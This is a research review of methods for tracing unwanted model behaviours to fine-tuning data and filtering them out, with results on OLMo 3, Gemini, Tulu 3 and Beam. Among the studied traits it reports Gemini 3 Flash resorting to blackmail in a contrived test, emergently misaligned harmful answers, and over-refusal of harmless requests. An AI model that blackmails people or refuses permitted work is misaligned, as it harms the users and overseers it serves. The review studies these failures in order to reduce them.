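Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate what would happen if one example counted slightly more in training. Let $f(\theta)$ measure the behaviour, for instance as the log-probability that the model gives to answers showing it, and let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$. The score is

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

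where $H$, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the finished model. Without $H$, this would be a comparison of gradients much like the one in LESS. The inverse of $H$ gives more weight to directions in which the rest of the data holds the model's weights only loosely. For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so researchers use an approximation called EK-FAC.

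The formula describes a tiny change in the weight of one example. Stretching it to cover the removal of a whole set $S$ from $N$ examples gives

$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z\in S} I_f(z)$$

which assumes that the effects of the examples simply add up. They don't if the examples are redundant. Suppose 500 examples teach the same habit and any 50 would be enough. Removing one of them changes nothing, and neither does removing 400.

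A probe is cheaper. It is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations to separate answers that strongly show the behaviour from answers that show the opposite. If $h(x)$ is the average activation on example $x$, $\mu$ is the average over the training set and $\hat{w}$ is the direction that the classifier has learned, the score is

$$s(x)=\hat{w}^{\top}\left(h(x)-\mu\right)$$

Activation-shift methods compare the model before and after tuning. They find the average direction $\hat{v}$ in which tuning moved the activations on questions that bring out the behaviour, then check whether it moved them the same way on a training example:

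$$s(x)=\hat{v}^{\top}\left(h_{\text{after}}(x)-h_{\text{before}}(x)\right)$$

The simplest method is to have another language model read each example and grade it.

Only influence functions are designed to estimate directly which training examples caused a behaviour. Judges and probes measure how closely an example resembles the behaviour, so researchers who use them are assuming that the examples that resemble it also caused it.

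### A mixture with a known cause

Rosser and Lee tried all four methods in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda). They began with a positive control, a case where they already knew which examples caused the problem. They used emergent misalignment, in which a model tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

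The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and trained a new model on the other 6,000.

| How they chose the 6,000 to remove | Bad-advice examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 1,751 | 12.15% |
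| Activation shift | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Model as judge | 163 | 0.00% |
| Known source of each example | 0 | 0.00% |

Removing the examples the judge picked worked as well as removing examples with perfect knowledge of which ones were responsible. Removing the examples EK-FAC picked lowered the rate from 18.72% to 12.15%, but removing examples at random produced most of that drop.

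This was an easy test, because half of the data was bad, all of the bad data came from one recognisable source, and the methods could remove as many examples as there were bad ones. Removing only some of the bad examples is much less effective. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to broader questions were then misaligned. Removing the most influential 20% of the examples lowered this to about 40%, while removing a random 20% hardly changed it. The difference is small but probably real, since they trained 12 models per condition.

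Another of their experiments may explain this result. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice, about 295 examples, was enough to make the model as misaligned as training on the full set. A 20% cut still left about 4,700 examples.

*Concept Influence* (2026) reports larger effects from filtering data that included misaligned examples. Removing the top-scoring examples substantially reduced misalignment in every setting, and training on only the top 10–20% could make a model worse than training on the full mixture.

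### Seven habits of OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee then studied behaviours that nobody had planted. They used OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data as well as the weights. They started with a 7-billion-parameter version that had been through pretraining and "mid-training", a further 100 billion tokens focused on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the official SFT data.

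They looked for behaviours that differed between the mid-trained and tuned models and settled on seven:

- using bold text and other formatting;
- presenting both sides of a question;
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism;
- leaning politically liberal;
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions;
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid;
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user.

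For each scoring method, the researchers removed the top 10% of the examples and retrained. In a second round, they removed the top 25% and retrained again. Each behaviour had 100 test questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers.

Whichever method chose the examples, removing them generally worked no better than removing random ones. The exception was refusal, where the judge and the probe chose the most effective examples to remove.

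The most surprising result is that removing the 2,500 top-ranked examples did not make the model less likely to tell people that their feelings are valid. Only about 50 of the examples, or roughly 0.2%, contain the word "valid" along with a word such as "feelings" or "concern".

Removing the examples that the probe linked to ethical frameworks sharply reduced mentions of those frameworks, but this apparent success reflected a failed training run. The resulting model had barely become an assistant, and it scored like the untuned model on every other behaviour too.

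For the habit of presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also removed increasing amounts of data in the order the judge had ranked it. The habit declined, but it declined just as fast when they removed random examples. For bold text, they instead stripped the bold markers from the training answers and retrained, but the share of the new model's answers that used bold did not fall.

### What a model learns from code alone

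If a few examples teach a habit, a model trained without them shouldn't learn it. Rosser and Lee tuned the mid-trained model on only coding problems in one run and only reasoning and science problems in another. Every habit except refusal still became more common, including the liberal lean and the both-sides answers, although bold text and validating feelings increased less than with the full mixture.

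The researchers suggest two explanations. The lesson may be spread so thinly across the data that no single subset contains it. Alternatively, the mid-trained model may already have these habits as part of an assistant character, which almost any assistant-like training brings out.

Subliminal learning shows that a lesson can be spread thinly across training data. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from data with no visible connection to it, such as a liking for dogs from another model's lists of numbers. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, found that scoring whole examples worked for some combinations of model and animal but not others. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, scoring whole examples had almost no effect except for dogs. Scoring individual tokens usually worked better, possibly because the signal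 is in a few tokens scattered across many examples.

Rosser and Lee's evidence suggests, though, that the model already had most of the seven habits before SFT. When they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," its scores moved towards those of the tuned model, and for some habits matched them. They also took answers from the official SFT model, cut them off just before a habit appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue. It usually showed the habit. Refusal and validating feelings were the exceptions, so the model apparently learned those two during SFT.

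The researchers also ran the reverse test for refusal. They took the 25% of examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding-only data. The model began to refuse again, and did so more often than the model trained with only the top 10% of refusal examples removed. Removing these examples weakens refusal and adding them restores it, which is good evidence that they teach the model to refuse.

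The add-back test is not very precise, because it adds back a quarter of the data, about 6,250 examples, and many of them probably have little to do with refusal. A random quarter of the original mixture would also have included some refusals, so adding that to the coding problems instead would show how much the ranking contributed.

### Replacing answers instead of dropping prompts

A month earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had run into the same problem with Gemini. It had reason to expect filtering to work, since Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes most of the model's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and SFT. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026), the team reports that filtering often does surprisingly little, and looks for the reason by studying three unwanted traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

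- **Negative emotion:** the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.
- **Date confusion:** it doubts that the year is really 2026 when summarising documents from that year.
- **Blackmail:** it resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

The team took 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data and tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the source of the answers. The model showed date confusion and blackmail when tuned on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It largely did not when tuned on OLMo's original answers, which came from two other companies' models. Answers from two further teacher models gave similar results. The teacher's answers were therefore the main cause of these two traits. Negative emotion fell when the team switched to OLMo's prompts, and the choice of teacher had little effect on it.

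The team then looked for the prompts that mattered most. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had a date in at least one of their two answers, and 540 had role play in at least one. The table shows how date confusion changed when the team treated the 734 date prompts differently from the rest.

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| From Gemini | From Gemini | Present |
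| From OLMo's data | From Gemini | Removed |
| None (prompts dropped) | From Gemini | Almost unchanged |
| From Gemini | From OLMo's data | Present |

The result was the same for blackmail with the 540 role-play prompts. For each trait, changing the answers to 5–7% of the prompts removed the trait, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect.

A model retrained without a deleted example still generalises from the others. If the remaining Gemini answers show milder forms of the behaviour in the deleted example, the model can still learn that behaviour from them. A replacement answer shows the model what to do instead.

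The date prompts seem to be specifically linked to date confusion, because changing the answers to other groups of prompts had no more effect than changing the answers to the same number of randomly chosen prompts. The link between role play and blackmail is less specific, since almost every change affected blackmail. It increased even when Gemini's answers were used for just 89 prompts that one of the models had refused. Role play may be only one of many sources of that behaviour.

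The team started with seven possible explanations for why filters fail. The table combines the two about prompts. Its right-hand column applies to date confusion and blackmail.

| Explanation | What the results suggest |
|---|---|
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the tuning data | Weakened, because other teachers' answers largely removed it |
| The prompts cause it, either by being unusual or by leaving the right behaviour open | Weakened, because the same prompts gave different results with different teachers |
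| Subliminal learning from a teacher with the same initial weights | Weakened, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash began from different weights |
| The data revives a single Gemini character learned in pretraining | Weakened in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter | Still open |
| The model infers what kind of assistant would write the remaining answers, and that assistant has the trait | Still open |

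The trait may survive because the filter missed mild examples of it, or because every remaining answer implies a character that has it. These explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict that the trait survives when its obvious examples are removed. In principle, a good enough filter could help only in the first case, by catching the mild examples.

### Rewriting the most influential answers

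Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, made a similar comparison with influence functions. They ranked 64,000 examples from the Tulu 3 instruction data by influence on a chosen behaviour. They selected 1,600 (2.5%) and either deleted them, doubled their weight in the loss or rewrote their answers. They did the same with random sets of 1,600.

The main test was whether a model admits that it can't answer an unanswerable question. Across four models from three families, deleting influential examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes pushed the behaviour the wrong way. Rewriting the same examples had a much stronger effect in the intended direction.

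They then repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. In the table, "influence" means the 1,600 examples predicted to contribute most to refusal, and higher scores are better.

| Change to the 1,600 examples | Chosen by | WildJailbreak (harmful requests) | HarmBench (harmful requests) | XSTest (harmless requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.2% | 84.1% | 51.6% |
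| Deleted | Influence | 78.4% | 82.5% | 47.2% |
| Deleted | Random | 76.3% | 80.6% | 60.0% |
| Weight doubled | Influence | 77.9% | 81.6% | 53.6% |
| Weight doubled | Random | 79.3% | 85.3% | 52.4% |
| Rewritten as refusals | Influence | 88.0% | 85.9% | 25.2% |
| Rewritten as refusals | Random | 79.5% | 84.4% | 50.4% |
| Rewritten to comply | Influence | 33.4% | 41.6% | 25.2% |
| Rewritten to comply | Random | 34.6% | 63.1% | 44.4% |

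Rewriting the influential answers as refusals raised the WildJailbreak score by nearly 9 points but halved the score on harmless XSTest requests. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to over-refusal, which is probably right in this case. But the XSTest score fell just as far when they rewrote the answers to comply, and over-refusal can't easily explain that. The replacement answers were stock sentences, such as a bare promise to carry out the request, so the model may have learned to agree without helping.

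Putting new refusals in random places changed almost nothing, so influence scores did help to find good places for them. But rewriting 1,600 randomly chosen answers so that they complied cut the WildJailbreak score by more than half, and those examples can't have been the main source of the model's refusals. So if a behaviour disappears after a rewrite, it may still have come from other examples, and the new answers may have overridden it.

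In the Gemini experiment, replacing the answers to the date prompts removed date confusion. For the same reason, that alone would not prove that the original answers had taught it. Gemini's answers to those prompts also produced date confusion when all the other answers came from OLMo's data, which is stronger evidence.

Refusal seems to survive the loss of some of its training examples but not nearly all of them. In the deletion rows, removing the examples with the most predicted influence on refusal barely weakened it. This seems to contradict Rosser and Lee, but the cut was only 2.5% instead of 10% or 25%, and EK-FAC chose the examples instead of a judge or a probe. Tulu 3 also contains a good deal of curated safety data, so plenty of refusals probably remained. When Zahraei and colleagues used a judge to remove nearly all of the cautious answers from Tulu 3, safety collapsed.

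Removal can also work on preference data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, examined how DPO led OLMo 2 7B to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers ranked 378,000 preference pairs with an activation-based method, a forerunner of the one Rosser and Lee used. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

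Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63% without increasing over-refusal. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%. Reversing examples again worked better than removing them, but removal had a much larger effect than it had on OLMo 3's general habits. This may be because these pairs explicitly rewarded the unwanted behaviour, so they were easy to identify and few other examples encouraged the same behaviour.

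### Objections to the OLMo 3 result

The most obvious weakness of the OLMo 3 study is its shortened training run. By Rosser and Lee's grading, their tuned model gave a usable answer as an assistant only 49% of the time, against 98% for the official version. With 100 questions per behaviour and about half of the answers unusable, they could easily have missed a modest benefit from filtering. A longer run wouldn't necessarily make filtering more effective, though, because the full dataset is about a hundred times as large and probably contains many more redundant examples of each habit.

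Another objection is that the model had seen assistant-like data before the experiment began. Its mid-training included Tulu 3 data, which the developers later reused for the SFT set, so filtering the SFT set cannot remove what the model learned from that data during mid-training.

To test whether earlier exposure explained the failure, the researchers started from the model as it was before mid-training and tuned it for four times as long. Removing suspected examples then worked somewhat better, especially the 10% cut aimed at validating feelings, and training on a narrow subject produced fewer of the general habits. Earlier exposure therefore explains part of the failure. But they tested removal on only two behaviours, and still found its effect surprisingly small.

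The judge's instructions may not have suited every habit either. For every behaviour, the instructions were to ignore the subject of an example and look for signs of deference, uncritical agreement and hedging. That makes sense for both-sides answers but much less for bold text. However, the same instructions worked almost perfectly in the positive control and well for refusal.

The bold-text result is the least secure. A reader attempted a quick replication with Claude's help and found that removing bold from the right examples did reduce bold text in the model's answers. The reader said the original test had edited only the coding data. The reader also found bold text in 69% of the mid-trained model's answers, compared with 29% in the original study. Different questions or prompt formats could explain this gap, and the reader warned that the replication might contain errors. Until someone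 repeats the test with shared code and data, the original result is weak evidence that editing training data can't change a habit.

### Why refusals may respond when other habits do not

Refusal differs from most of the other habits in three ways that should make it easier to remove by filtering. First, the mid-trained model hardly refused at all, even with a prompt that brought out its other assistant habits, so there was no earlier refusal habit for it to return to. Second, training on code did not teach refusal, so the rest of the data was a poor substitute for the missing examples. Third, refusals are easy to recognise, because a judge or a probe can readily detect a harmful request and an answer that declines it. A filter can therefore find most of them, which matters if a few remaining examples are enough to preserve the behaviour.

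The habit of validating feelings complicates this account. The model seems to have learned it during SFT, and the phrase is rare and easy to spot, yet filtering failed to remove it. The model may have learned a generally warm manner from thousands of conversations, with telling people their feelings are valid as part of that manner. If so, the behaviour depends on whether other examples imply it, and counting only the examples that show it openly would be misleading.

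None of these studies tested safety disclaimers, so applying their findings to disclaimers is an inference. A warning that appears only alongside refusals of harmful requests would probably respond to filtering much as refusals do. A general tendency to add caveats looks more like the habit of presenting both sides, which persisted after every targeted removal. If so, deleting the examples that contain such caveats might change little, and rewriting their answers would probably work better. That would fit Li and colleagues' Singapore experiment, in which editing out statements about being an AI made Llama 3 far less safe.

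## Evidence from the training recipes of released models

Developers who release models have to choose between curation and quantity at full scale, and a few publish their choices. But developers also choose data because it is cheap, has a clear licence or is ready in time. So a recipe is good evidence about a dataset only if the developer also trained a version of the model without that dataset.

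### Llama 2's 27,540 examples

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on building the chat models of that name, was an early endorsement of small, careful datasets by a large company. Meta started with public instruction data but found that much of it lacked quality and diversity, especially for dialogue. It set aside millions of these examples and had annotators write new requests and answers, some for helpfulness and some for safety. Meta reports that results "notably improved". It stopped at 27,540 examples and noted the similarity to LIMA.

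Their account of the switch gives no figures for the improvement. The new examples also had different authors and a different focus from the old ones, so the improvement may have had little to do with using fewer examples.

Meta stopped collecting human-written answers after comparing 180 of them with the tuned model's own and finding that the model's were often as good. Paying people to write more seemed wasteful, so Meta put more of its effort into having them compare pairs of answers. It wanted quantity at this stage and collected about 1.4 million comparisons, over 50 times the number of written examples. The models trained to predict people's preferences were still improving as the data grew.

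Only 18% of the safety comparisons paired a safe preferred answer with an unsafe alternative. In another 35%, both answers were unsafe. Guan and colleagues later got much better results from preference training by keeping only pairs of the first kind.

### Tulu 3 with and without its safety data

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives a much more complete recipe. Its SFT mixture has 939,344 examples, of which 110,983 (11.8%) are for safety and "non-compliance". WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supply 50,000 each. The other 10,983 come from CoCoNot, which covers unsafe requests and others that a model should not simply carry out, such as incomplete or unanswerable ones. The researchers replaced the original WildGuardMix answers, which came from a weaker model, with new ones from GPT-4o.

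They then removed one kind of data at a time and retrained Llama 3.1 8B. The counts below come from their list of datasets, and the last column is calculated from their individual scores.

| Data removed | Examples removed | Safety score | Average of the other 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.1 | 57.1 |
| Safety and non-compliance | 110,983 | 74.7 | 56.5 |
| WildChat (users' conversations with GPT-4) | 100,000 | 95.2 | 55.6 |
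| Synthetic "persona" tasks | about 285,000 | 93.9 | 55.3 |
| Mathematics | about 334,000 | 93.5 | 55.0 |

The WildChat row is a useful control because nearly as many examples were removed as in the safety row. Removing WildChat's 100,000 ordinary conversations raised the safety score by 2 points, while removing the safety data lowered it by 18. That difference must come from the content of the safety data rather than the amount of training. However, the safety set is very large, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it was needed.

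Removing the safety data lowered the average of the other tests by 0.6 points, so the data did no visible harm to other skills. This is further evidence against the idea that training a model on cautious answers damages its other skills. The drop is small, but the same model's overall average varied by only 0.3 points across five random seeds.

Even the model trained without the safety data scored about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (75.2). The rest of the mixture probably contained many cautious answers, since much of it came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. When Zahraei and colleagues removed cautious answers from the whole mixture, their safety score fell much further. The two sets of scores may not be directly comparable, but models clearly also learn caution from datasets that aren't labeled as safety data.

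Lambert and colleagues also trained on smaller samples of the mixture, keeping its proportions the same. Average performance kept improving as the samples grew to the full set, although the TruthfulQA score fell.

### Harmless requests in the safety set

Besides harmful requests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix include harmless ones that resemble them, both plain and disguised. These contrastive requests have helpful answers, so the model can't do well in training by refusing every request that contains a dangerous-looking word. Lambert and colleagues say that prompts like those in CoCoNot helped prevent over-refusal, but the removal experiment took out the harmful and harmless requests together.

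*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained five models on refusals alone, with no harmless requests in the data. Three of them were refusing more than 80% of harmless requests by the tenth update, and the other two by the thirtieth.

Adding helpful examples fixed much of this, but the best proportion depended on the model. For ALLaM, raising the helpful share from 70% to 95% cut refusals of harmless requests from 28.1% to 17.7%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only from 94.7% to 92.4%. Fanar refused just 79.0% of harmful requests at the same 95% share. Some runs had more training than others, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a developer who copies another recipe's percentage could easily get a different result.

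Some evidence also supports drawing safety requests from several sources. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced WildGuardMix and used it to train a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. Leaving disguised requests out of the training data lowered the classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by more than 8 points on disguised prompts. Leaving out real users' messages lowered it by about 10 points on a test made of such messages. Because a classifier only labels text, a chat model might depend either less or more on this variety.

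### The same safety data in a larger mixture

For OLMo 3, Ai2 reused the safety requests from Tulu 3 in mixtures more than twice as large. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Instruct models, which answer directly, and Think models, which reason before answering. The table gives their safety scores after each stage of training, alongside those of Tulu 3.

| Model | Safety examples in SFT | Share of SFT examples | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
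|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 110,983 | 11.8% | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 110,983 | 11.8% | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct 7B | 110,295 | 5.1% | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 110,295 | 5.1% | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B | 89,642 | 4.0% | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| OLMo 3 Think 32B | 86,224 | 3.8% | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

The Instruct mixture has nearly the same number of safety examples as Tulu 3, but they make up less than half as large a share of the mixture, and the final scores are similar. The number of safety examples may therefore matter more than the percentage, a question that the experiments of Bianchi and colleagues left open. This is weak evidence because the starting models differ, and the Instruct models began from Think models that had already trained on nearly 90,000 safety examples.

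The Think models scored about 25 points lower after SFT, although they were trained on mostly the same safety requests. The answers to those requests came from DeepSeek-R1, and training on its reasoning had also worked poorly for safety in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Long mathematical reasoning also fills much of the Think mixture, so the safety examples probably supplied a much smaller share of the training signal. We can't tell from the recipe how much each factor contributed to the lower scores.

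Ai2 tested the safety data separately by adding up to 100,000 safety examples to a base mixture of 100,000 others. In the Think experiments, the average of nine tests rose from 39.2 to 40.9. In the Instruct experiments, the average of eight tests fell from 29.0 to 27.0, the lowest result for any kind of added data. Much of that drop came from lower programming scores, but adding data on following precise instructions reduced those scores almost as much. Neither set of results includes a safety test, so they show only how the safety data affected other abilities.

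### Beam's 1.6%

Reflection released Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, in November 2026. It trained two "teacher" models, one for tasks such as coding and one for alignment, and merged their abilities into the final model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), safety examples made up 1.62% of the alignment teacher's SFT examples but 0.18% of the tokens, so the average safety example was about a ninth as long as the average SFT example.

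The published breakdown gives only percentages, so a share of 1.62% could still be a large number of examples. It would be 16,200 in a set of a million, but only about 16 in a set the size of LIMA.

Reflection put a lot of work into this small share, using a cycle that it repeated several times:

1. It trained a model on the current data.
2. It searched for requests that made this model give harmful answers or refuse harmless requests.
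3. It gave another model its safety policy and had it write several answers to each request, with reasoning.
4. A judge model discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones.
5. A further model rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy, and the results joined the training data.

Selecting requests that the current model fails on is different from rating answers for quality. The resulting set should contain few examples of what the model can already do, so this plausibly gets more from each example. However, the account of Beam's safety training includes no comparison with randomly chosen safety requests or with a model trained without the set.

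In one comparison, Reflection kept the data and recipe the same but enlarged the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. The same safety examples can therefore produce a different balance between safety and over-refusal in a larger model.

### Disclaimers in the published recipes

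Developers of open models routinely search for some kinds of disclaimer in their training data, usually to remove them. Lambert and colleagues discarded answers that contained information about other models or their developers. For OLMo 3, Ai2 also removed mentions of date cutoffs. Both filters would catch GPT-4's caveats in the Singapore data. Ai2 then added a few hundred examples of its own about its models' identity.

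Reflection also filtered in the opposite direction, removing answers in which the model guessed instead of admitting its limits when a request needed current information or missing tools. It added a small set of factual questions, with answers in which the model declined to guess for about two-thirds of them. Reflection used "I don't know" as the answer only for questions that an earlier version of Beam never got right in repeated tests.

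In effect, these choices keep a statement about a model's limits only if it is true of the model being trained. But Ai2 applied its filters together with others for repetition and incomplete answers, so we can't tell from the finished models whether this kind of filtering made them safer.

### How much later training changes

The choice of SFT data matters less if later training overwrites what a model learns from it. Google DeepMind tested this by giving the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT on Gemini's own mixture, then comparing them with the production models. The SFT-only and production versions scored similarly on all the tests, which covered unsafe answers, over-refusal, ethical dilemmas, cheating on a programming task and 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

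The result surprised the researchers, who warned that it might not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. One reader asked how much of the effect came from pretraining, since the comparison has no model without SFT. Another asked whether "SFT" included training on the outputs of a model that had been given special instructions. A third suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak, in which case we could learn little from the similarity about what such training can do.

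Other recipes support that last objection. When Ai2 extended reinforcement learning on OLMo 3 Think 32B from 750 steps to 2,300, the model's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The training requests had no safety category, although some came from Tulu 3's data and may have included safety requests. Preference training lowered the safety scores of the two Tulu 3 models in the table by 5 or 6 points.

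Reflection offers a way to reconcile these results. In its reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each request, and training pushes it towards those with above-average rewards. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that show some behaviour, $L$ its log-odds, $\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, and $g$ the reward advantage of those answers over the others, in standard deviations. Then, approximately,

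$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. If the reward favours the behaviour, it spreads. If the reward is indifferent ($g \approx 0$), the behaviour stays at the level that SFT left it. Gemini's results would look the same whether reinforcement learning can't change safety or Google's rewards happened to be neutral about the behaviours tested.

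The equation may also explain why a small number of SFT examples can matter. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 when half of the answers show a behaviour but only about 0.01 when 1% do, so reinforcement learning works very slowly on behaviour that is almost absent. Reflection deliberately included a little SFT data for each principle it planned to reinforce later. A related equation, with its constant fitted on one run, predicted reward improvements across 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79.

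During Beam's reinforcement learning, the alignment teacher's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% and its helpful answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5%, both in relative terms. Merging the teachers then lowered refusals by 4.4% and raised helpful answers by 9.9%. If each figure is relative to the stage before, Beam ended within about 4% of its SFT level on both measures, so comparing only the SFT and final models would miss most of the change.

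### The runs that developers leave out

Comparing the recipes doesn't isolate the effect of the data either, because Llama 2, Tulu 3 and Beam also differ in their starting models, teachers, later training and tests.

Agreement between recipes can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Lambert and colleagues describe CoCoNot, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix as building on their own earlier work, and OLMo 3 reused the same requests, so the two Ai2 recipes are closer to one source of evidence than to two independent ones.

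Developers also mostly publish the recipe that worked. If Meta or Reflection had tried a safety set a tenth of the size, the result would be more useful here than the final mixture, whether the smaller set did just as well or far worse. Menezes and colleagues are an exception. They describe three successive versions of their safety set, which they revised because the early ones did not achieve both safety and helpfulness, and they report a failed attempt at preference training. But they judged the intermediate versions on only 50 requests.
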